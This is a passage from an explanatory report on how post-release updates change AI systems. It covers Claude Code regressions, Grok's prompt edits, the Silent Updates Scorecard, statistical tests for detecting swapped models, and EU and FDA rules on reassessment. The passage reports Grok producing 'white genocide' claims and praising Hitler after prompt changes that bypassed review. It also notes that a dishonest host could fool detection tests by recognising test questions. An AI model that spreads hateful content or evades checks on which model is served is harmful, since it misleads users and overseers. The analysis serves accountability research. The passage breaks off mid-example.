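The deletion bug had got past human and automated code reviewers and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave the same code to its newest model, Opus 4.7, with enough context, the model found the bug, but its predecessor did not.

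Seven months after Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. But the earlier promise was mainly about servers, and these faults were in a product built on top of them. They did not affect customers who used the models through the API. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality.

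### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies in public to people who tag it on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that a change to its system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI called the edit unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process, but did not name the person responsible. Platformer pointed out that Musk often shares similar claims. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

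Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the underlying language model had not changed. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code in the system had added a set of retired instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff found the harmful lines by removing parts of the text and comparing the results, a method known as ablation. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging, so in a thread full of hate speech it wrote more hate speech.

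The review that xAI promised in May was meant to cover employees' edits to the prompt. In July an edit to other code had the same effect as editing the prompt, and a check on the prompt alone could have missed it. The monitoring xAI promised did not lead to a quick shutdown either. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept running until mid-afternoon, 16 hours after the update.

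The incident then affected the answers of xAI's newest model, Grok 4, which could search the web. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched online and found a viral meme in which it called itself MechaHitler, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI responded by changing the prompt again.

### How many updates could add risk

These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to the average update. The Future Society analysed a broader sample of 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers list their changes, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm that spreads through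 many products.

They found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. (Neither percentage gives a whole number of 143 changelogs, so the researchers presumably worked from a slightly different total.)

The larger figure counts updates that could raise risk, for example by adding a feature, increasing a model's capabilities or making it available to more people. An update counts whether or not it harmed anyone. The updates that The Future Society considers serious enough for a full risk assessment include Mistral's addition of web search to its chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. Most new features would probably count under such a broad definition. The 4.8% figure may understate safety work, because a developer can improve safety within a larger update.

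Changelogs can also be incomplete. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the April 2025 update did not describe the changes in enough detail, so anyone classifying the update from them would probably have missed the flattery. The study is therefore best read as a rough count of updates that might deserve a closer look.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Another approach is to give two versions of a model the same tasks. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but the argument over the results still matters to anyone who tests updates.

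| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6% | 23.4% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Multi-step questions, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
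| Code that runs exactly as given | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical exam questions, correct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles, exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Many people took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that the results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. A model may be able to do something but not do it when given a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from pre-training, which developers do not repeat for an update, whereas fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. In the coding task, the June version of GPT-4 had started to add other text around its code. Its answers failed because they would no longer run as programs with that text included, even if the code was right.

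The newsletter also found a flaw in the prime-number task. The researchers had at first used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the newsletter tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing.

The revised figures in the table come from 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March version still scores 84%. It recognised about 70% of the composites. This appears to contradict the newsletter's result, probably because the newsletter left out composites with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts, and about 95% of composites in the range tested have one. The March version could apparently spot many easy cases without being able to do the full calculation. This is a real difference from the June version, but much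 smaller than a collapse in mathematical ability.

The two versions also responded differently to instructions. Chen and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March. In June the instruction made almost no difference, because the model mostly skipped the steps and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The newsletter was right about capability, but as it acknowledged, knowing that a different prompt might fix the problem is little help to a company whose product has stopped working. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI conceded at the time that performance on some tasks might get worse even as most measures improved. The same problem affects safety testing, because most safety tests measure how a system responds to certain prompts. Their results can therefore go out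 of date while the model's underlying abilities stay the same.

### Why frequent updates can be safer

A rule against changing a system after it passes its tests would stop updates from introducing new faults, but it would also stop developers from fixing existing ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each ended the failures described here by changing the system again. Attackers also keep developing new methods after launch, so a system that isn't updated becomes easier to attack as those methods spread. Anthropic added a new classifier for Fable 5 after the discovery of one such method.

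Updates also bring ordinary benefits, such as greater accuracy. The Future Society found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

How long to test a fix depends on how much harm the delay would allow. If an attack succeeds 50 times a day, testing a finished fix for another week allows 350 more successful attacks. If there is a 5% chance that the fix contains a serious fault which the extra week would reveal, waiting is worthwhile only if that fault would do more harm than 7,000 successful attacks (350 ÷ 0.05). A narrow change to a filter is unlikely to be that dangerous, but retraining a model with hundreds of millions of users might be. Releasing the fix in stages limits the damage from a hidden fault, but leaves users who haven't yet received it open to the attack.

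## Whether outsiders can tell which version they are using

A developer's safety report is useful to a customer only if it describes the system the customer is using, and developers often change their systems after testing them.

Police have a similar problem with evidence. They record everyone who handles a blood sample, so that a court can be confident that the laboratory tested the sample from the crime scene. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, apply this idea, called a chain of custody, to AI. The chain needs three links:

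- The developer names, in its safety report, the exact snapshot that the testers used. A snapshot is one fixed version with a permanent name.
- The company serves that same snapshot to customers.
- An outsider can check that it does.

Outsiders struggle to tell which version they are using partly because some names don't identify one. "GPT-5" is a family of products, while gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, or fixed version. An alias is a name that stays the same while the developer changes the version behind it, which saves customers from editing their software at every release. The alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it changed across ten releases in nineteen months. A business that tested deepseek-chat only in the first month would have been relying on results for a model that DeepSeek had since replaced.

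DeepSeek listed those releases in its public notes, so the changes were not silent. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when no disclosure links the change in behaviour to a named version and a date. Their definition also covers changes to filters and instructions.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published scores for nine developers, based on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The questions covered topics such as version names, release notes, retirement dates and safety reports. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals, because a developer can earn points for giving long notice of retirements even if its chain of custody is broken.

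| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the tested snapshot in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match the served system to an evaluation | 0 |
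| Ties its usage policy to particular versions | 0 |

A lack of testing doesn't explain the zeros. OpenAI published a 40-page report on GPT-5 with separate safety scores for variants such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API offers dated snapshots, but OpenAI does not specify in the report which snapshots produced the scores.

Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall regard even this as partial. Anthropic says it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a sensible way to judge danger, but that figure may not describe the product on sale.

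An API usually returns a model name with each answer, but the company supplies that name, and even an exact name doesn't let outsiders check that the weights, instructions and filters match the ones in the evaluation. One of the models that Facchini tested kept its dated name for a year while its pattern of bias changed. Outsiders know even less about chatbots. Seven of the developers run both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using. A regulator who sees a failure in ChatGPT therefore can't tell whether businesses that use OpenAI's API have the same problem.

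One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score them again. For every question on which all nine companies got zero, they searched for counterexamples and found only cases that almost qualified, so those zeros deserve more trust than a gap of two or three points between companies. The scores cover only what the public can see. A company may keep good internal records, and a large customer may learn more under a private contract.

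### One name, several hosts

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts on four separate questions. Six hosts got three points and Fireworks AI got two, but hosts with similar scores differ in what they provide to customers. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit number format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the format.

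Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon kept one of Cohere's models for eleven months after Cohere dropped it.

The commercial host Replicate prevents the confusion that aliases cause by identifying each deployment by a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the deployment's contents. Changing a single bit of the contents changes the hash. A tester can publish the hash of the version they tested, and a customer can later call the version with the same hash. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this lets a tester confirm that the two versions are identical. That is true only if Replicate runs the files that the hash identifies, which customers still have to take on trust.

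### Permission to test

Outsiders who check a model for themselves may break their contracts. Six of the nine developers have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere, which came second in the Scorecard, prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a company could interpret as covering benchmarking.

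Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions. This seems harsh on the five, since an academic who publishes test results is not obviously building a rival product. Such a clause could still be used against testers, though. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. That was a dispute between rivals, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight, and rules on which changes should trigger a new assessment.

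### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers can detect many changes without the company's help. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. But if a model used to answer "blue" 60% of the time and now does so 40% of the time, something has probably changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Later methods have made the test much cheaper to run.

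Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed one for relays, resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. It has four steps:

1. Put five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, to a trusted source of the model 1,000 times each. The trusted source is usually the developer's own API.
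2. Put the same questions to the reseller 50 times each.
3. For each question, calculate how far the two sets of answers differ:

   χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The expected counts are those both sources would have if they shared the same distribution. The test then converts each χ² into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sources are the same. It combines the five p-values into one and raises an alarm if the result is 0.05 or less.

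Suppose the trusted source answers "blue" 600 times, "red" 300 times and "green" 100 times, and the reseller's counts are 20, 20 and 10. These counts give a χ² of 9.3 and a p-value of 0.009. The method for combining p-values gives most weight to the smallest, so that four uninformative questions do not mask a revealing one. If the other four questions each had a p-value of 0.5, the combined value would be 0.047, just low enough to raise an alarm.

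Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. This accuracy is weak evidence about false alarms, because only one in 16 cases involved an honest reseller. The test could flag nearly 8% of honest resellers and still be 99.5% accurate overall. The intended false alarm rate is 5%, which would mean about 18 false alarms a year for someone who checked an honest reseller every day. Anyone who runs the test routinely needs a stricter threshold, or a second test before accusing a reseller.

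A customer can use the same arithmetic to compare a service with its own past, by saving January's answers as the reference. But the customer can't tell from an alarm what has changed. Miao and colleagues often got an alarm when they changed only the instructions or settings and kept the same model. With DeepSeek's Flash model, a request for lowercase answers set one off at least 99% of the time. These are false alarms for someone looking for dishonest resellers, but they are useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its service has changed, since Grok's worst failures came from changes to its instructions.

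Continuous monitoring requires even cheaper tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and the hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services they could reach return these probabilities.

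The group's next method needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely output. At the least random setting, a model gives the same answer to most prompts every time, but its answer to one of these prompts varies between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

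To find such prompts, the researchers send random short prompts three times each and keep any that get more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of the 131 services they tried. Each later check also uses only three answers per prompt, and a model that still splits evenly between two answers will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore average the results over five prompts. In trials on small open-weight models, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year.

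They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog, where it said it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The other seven have no such direct confirmation.

A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The tester runs the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for differences that affect all the answers, such as a setting that makes them more random, the tester counts those that are still very improbable. When simulated hosts swapped 10% of answers, the test caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests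 that cost less than 16 cents. It wrongly flagged each ordinary honest service in at most 6.9% of trials. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught the swap at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. The tester also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this test on closed models such as Claude.

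A dishonest host could still pass such a test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, cautions that these tests cover only the questions in the sample. The host could also learn to recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model.

These methods also don't show whether a service is running the model that was evaluated for safety, because they compare the service with another service or with its own past. Safety evaluators could provide a baseline for that comparison by putting Miao and colleagues' five questions to the model during the evaluation and publishing the results. Judging by the costs in that study, this would add less than a dollar. Keeping some of the questions private would make cheating harder.

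### When users know about a change but can't explain it

A user who knows which version they have may still not know how an update affects their work. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters identical details for a second patient and gets a different diagnosis. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the doctor's inability to understand why the diagnoses differ.

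Retraining can make a model less accurate for some patients, so the newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. The doctor has also learned from experience when to trust the system, and after an update, that experience may mislead them. Hatherley cites research in which updates made people and AI perform much worse together until the people adjusted. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses from the "same" system on the same day.

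Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject both of the simplest policies. Telling users about every update would bury the important ones, while telling them nothing would leave them relying on outdated experience. Their alternative starts with a set of measurements that matter for the system's purpose, such as its accuracy for particular groups. If an update moves the results into a different band, the company must consider stronger action, such as restoring the old version or having the system reassessed. If the results stay in the same band, the company applies this rule:

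disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the list of results from when the system entered use, m(t) is the list after the update, and ε is the threshold. Δ is the distance between the two lists, which could be the sum of the differences.

Their example is a system that advises emergency doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient or wait. New software on the hospital's scanners changes the images, so the company retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients.

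Suppose an update raises accuracy from 0.91 to 0.92 and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer from 0.30 to 0.38. Then Δ is 0.09, and with a threshold of 0.05 the company must disclose the update. If the company had measured only accuracy, Δ would be 0.01 and it would not have to tell the doctors. The rule therefore depends heavily on the choice of measurements. Ferrario and Hatherley leave that choice, and the threshold, to be justified case by case.

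Doctors would see a notice of a line or two in the software they already use, with the date and the group of patients affected. Managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full records. The hospital would also confirm that it had received the notice, which matters if something goes wrong. Suppose that four days after the update, a junior doctor follows the system's advice and keeps a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre. The company can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but without a notice neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

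As written, the rule always compares the system with the first version in use, so it catches small updates that add up but misses a return to the old behaviour. If the company tells doctors about the change for elderly patients and reverses it six months later, Δ falls back to zero and no notice goes out, although the doctors have by then adjusted to the new version. Comparing each update with the version users were last told about would fix this.

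It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer can't know which measurements matter to every customer. The maker of a CV-screening tool could choose its own measurements and rerun a few hundred old CVs after each change to the model, but only if it knows that the model has changed.

### How much to disclose

The risk of overload is a good reason to keep notices to doctors short, but not to withhold a public log, which customers can filter with software. Only two of the nine developers in the Scorecard offer their release notes in machine-readable form. A log of model changes need not be long, either. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found an average of 0.86 likely changes per service per year, though they counted only large ones. Changes to instructions and filters are probably more frequent.

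The name, date and hash of a snapshot reveal almost nothing about how the model works, so disclosing them is unlikely to give away trade secrets. Token probabilities reveal more. Chauvin and colleagues note that other researchers have used them to work out a model's internal dimensions and recover one of its layers, so a developer has a legitimate reason to withhold them. Regulators who want a chain of custody would do better to ask for named snapshots and hashes.

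Security is the strongest reason for withholding details of an update, because a detailed description of a new filter may help people get around it. It is harder to justify hiding that the filter has changed at all. Attackers find out anyway when a method stops working, but customers and auditors may not, because harmless questions, such as one about colours, are unlikely to trigger the filter. A company could publish the date and type of change immediately and keep the technical details private for as long as they would help an attacker.

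## When a regulated AI product must be assessed again

Under product-safety law, some updates require a new assessment, while others can go ahead without one because the maker described them and their limits in advance. The EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both combine these approaches. These rules work better for a tool with one job than for a general assistant or a system that keeps learning.

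### The EU test

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

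If someone later makes a *substantial modification*, the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, sets out the definition in Article 3(23) and the rule in Article 43(4). For a high-risk system already in use, they amount to three steps:

1. Check whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in the first conformity assessment. If so, and the effects stay within the limits assessed then, the update can go ahead.
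2. If not, check whether the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. If it does, the system needs a new assessment.
3. Check also whether the change alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. If it does, the system needs a new assessment even if it performs as well as before.

Under Article 43(4), systems that keep learning after launch can use the exemption in step 1 if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

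Whether an adapted model needs reassessment depends on the system's purpose, its risks and the adaptation's effect in practice, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026), which catalogues 48 ways to adapt a trained model. The technique and the size of the edit don't settle the question on their own.

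The law is somewhat unclear about how large the effect must be. Under Article 3(23), the change must affect compliance. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Almost any new model might affect compliance, so a literal reading of the preamble would require reassessment after nearly every model change. Under the article, a provider could test the new model first and reassess only if the results had changed. The article's wording is binding and also more practical.

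Schnurr points out that when a changed product must be assessed again, the Commission's guide to product rules allows the manufacturer to reuse tests and documents for anything the change does not affect.

### Three changes to a CV-screening tool

In the earlier example, firm B built a CV-screening tool on developer A's model and sells it to employer D. Hiring tools are on the high-risk list, but B can assess its own tool. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

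Suppose B planned for new versions of A's model in its first assessment, which allows a switch if, on a fixed set of 10,000 past applications, the tool shortlists women at no less than 0.9 times the rate for men. With the assessed version, the tool shortlisted 30% of women and 31% of men, a ratio of 0.97. With A's new version, the figures are 27% and 31%, a ratio of 0.87. The change falls outside B's limit, and a wider gap between men and women clearly bears on compliance. B must reassess the tool, adjust it until the ratio is back to at least 0.9, or stay on the old version for as long as A offers it. If the ratio had been 0.95, B could have switched the same day without a new assessment.

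This only works if B knows about the change. If B calls the model by an alias, employers may end up using an unassessed system without anyone at B having decided to change the model.

B adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to mark down unexplained gaps in employment. The edit takes a minute, but it lowers the scores of people who stopped work to raise children, most of whom are women. B needs a new assessment unless it had planned for the edit. A request for shorter explanations will usually be harmless, but Anthropic had to remove a limit on the length of Claude Code's answers that had looked harmless. B can't reliably tell which edits are harmless by reading them, so it should rerun the 10,000 applications after each one.

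A company using an AI product can cause similar problems without changing the instructions. Schnurr describes an employer that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants on the vendor's settings page. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor could deal with this in advance by testing the full range of settings and locking any that fail.

**A new use.** D starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. B assessed the tool for ranking outside applicants, so the purpose has changed and the tool needs a new assessment. D made the change, so D takes on the provider's duties. The case is less clear if D still ranks only outside applicants but extends the tool from bookkeepers to every job D advertises. If B described the purpose as "ranking job applicants", that description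 still covers D's use, even though B may never have tested the tool on a manager's CV.

B therefore has a reason to define its first assessment broadly. This takes more testing but covers more later changes, so B's customers pay for fewer reassessments when they want something new. Because B does its own assessment, it may also be tempted to set generous limits with little evidence. Public authorities can challenge this, but only once the tool is in use.

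### Cases the test handles badly

Small updates can add up. Five updates that each lower B's ratio by 0.02 take it from 0.97 to 0.87. Schnurr would keep routine changes outside the regime and suggests that the EU consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial one. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series of papers, and all three have an interest in light regulation of updates.) A less burdensome safeguard is to compare every update with the version that B assessed, rather than with the previous version. This fixed comparison was a weakness in Ferrario and Hatherley's rule for notifying doctors, but it suits reassessment because a system that has returned to its assessed behaviour needs no new assessment.

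An approved update to one system can also make another less safe. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses system A to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. System C, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses A's rating to set how sensitive its alarms are. A's vendor retrains it on newer data, within a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But C's vendor tested C with the old ratings. If A now rates more patients as low-risk, C's alarms will go off later for those patients. C is then less safe, although it hasn't changed and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

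Releasing an update gradually, starting with a small share of users, might require a new assessment. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions". A trial of a new version inside a high-risk service might therefore count as deploying a modified system, which would need its own assessment before the trial could begin. There is a separate legal route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but it requires a registered plan and the consent of the people involved. A company might skip a trial on 1% of users to avoid this much procedure.

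When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this. He recommends listing changes that do and don't count, as medical-device regulators already do. Another model is the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, which has a nearly identical definition. Under draft guidance on that law, companies were to consider whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely. The final version came out in July with 67 practical examples on this and other subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Such examples would help B more than another definition.

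### When the rules start to apply

B has some time to prepare. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026 and those for AI embedded in products a year later. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so EU lawmakers postponed the dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | CV-screening tool | 2 December 2027 |
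| Embedded in a regulated product | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system that is lawfully on the market before the rules apply to it stays exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including the conformity assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) treats this as the same test as substantial modification, although the European Union regulation words the two differently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, as the law firm Cooley also notes.

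The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone. B could launch in November 2027 and then avoid improvements that might bring its tool under the rules. That would be hard to sustain with a hosted model, since most of those in Facchini's test became unavailable within a year. When A retires its model, B has to move to another, and if that counts as a significant change of design, the exemption ends. A's schedule for retiring models could then determine when the law starts to protect D's applicants.

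### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* for AI. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, explain why such plans are needed. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients over time, so a model trained on old images gets worse. Until recently, each round of retraining required a new approval in both the US and the EU. Approvals were slow and expensive. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European notified bodies on one list could offer an audit within a year. As a result, manufacturers seldom updated their models, and hospitals went on using outdated ones.

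Under the FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results each new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

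The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make any change that follows the plan without asking the FDA again. A plan can cover retraining, a new type of scanner or, in some cases, a new group of patients. It can't cover a new intended use or a change that brings new risks.

Imagine software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The approved version finds 92% of clots. The plan allows retraining on new scans if each new version passes three checks, using 500 scans with clots and 1,000 without, none of which the manufacturer uses for training:

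- The share of clots found must have a lower 95% confidence limit of at least 88%.
- The software must wrongly flag no more than 12% of the scans without clots.
- For each make of scanner, the share of clots found must be no more than five percentage points below the approved version's.

The first retrained version finds 455 of the 500 clots, or 91%. With p as the share found and n as the number of scans, the lower limit is approximately

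p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.91 − 1.645 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 500) = 0.889

This lower limit is above 88%, so the manufacturer can release the version if it passes the other two checks. If the manufacturer had tested only 100 scans with clots, the same 91% would give a lower limit of 86.3%, and the version would fail. The confidence limit therefore stops a manufacturer from releasing an update based on a small test.

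The next version finds 465 clots, or 93%, which is better than the approved version. But the results differ by scanner:

| Scanner | Scans with clots | Found by approved version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make X | 400 | 368 (92%) | 380 (95%) |
| Make Y | 100 | 92 (92%) | 85 (85%) |
| Total | 500 | 460 (92%) | 465 (93%) |

The new version fails because of its results on make Y scanners. Under a plan that measured only the total, it would have gone to every hospital, including those that have only Y scanners. Part of the fall could be due to chance, since only 100 scans are involved. González and colleagues want manufacturers to choose the statistical tests before approval, and to decide then what happens when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. This is sensible, because a manufacturer that chooses its test after seeing the results may pick one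 that the update passes.

The EU's exemption for foreseen changes works in much the same way, and González and colleagues treat the two as one general approach. An important difference for a tool like B's is that the FDA reads a manufacturer's limits and can reject them, while B sets its own. Neither system defines what counts as better or worse performance, which is a weakness in both.

According to research that González and colleagues cite, only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. That research came out before the FDA finalised its guidance, so it can't show whether the plans solve the problem they are meant to address. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that older and current FDA submissions persistently lacked transparency and the technical detail needed to judge reliability and change. If the public documents leave out a plan's limits, a hospital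 can't check that an update stayed within them.

### When a changed system is still the same

Both legal approaches depend on someone being able to tell whether an updated system is still the one that passed its assessment. Philosophers call this problem the Ship of Theseus, after a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time until none of the originals remain.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. Many clinicians believe it is a different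 one and want a full reassessment. Twelve healthcare institutions in the country have bought licences, so the dispute affects more than one hospital.

According to Ferrario, a system stays the same, even if its parts change, when it has the same function, the same list of requirements (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and the same overall level of success in meeting them. By this standard, the new constraints and explanations turned the hospital's system into a different one, unless the provider had set them out beforehand. Stable accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because accuracy is only one of the requirements. Ferrario's standard is close to the AI Act's test, which also starts from purpose and performance.

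Taken literally, though, the standard is too strict, because an update that made the system slightly more accurate would change its level of success and so create a new system. The standard needs a tolerance, like the limits in an advance change plan. Combining all the requirements into one overall level can also hide a loss on one requirement if another improves, as the total did for the two scanners.

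Ferrario also considers whether two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, and finds no test for this in the AI Act. This matters for hosted services because, during a gradual release, some of B's customers use the new version and others the old one, so a fault report from one customer may not apply to the version another is using.

### Systems that learn while in use

Each change discussed so far happened on a known date, when somebody retrained a model or edited a line, and a tester could compare the versions before and after. But in continual learning, a model updates its weights from experience while people are using it, so there may be no clear boundary between versions.

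The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation of such a system expires. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Evaluators test it, find that it refuses to write malware and approve it. Over the next six months:

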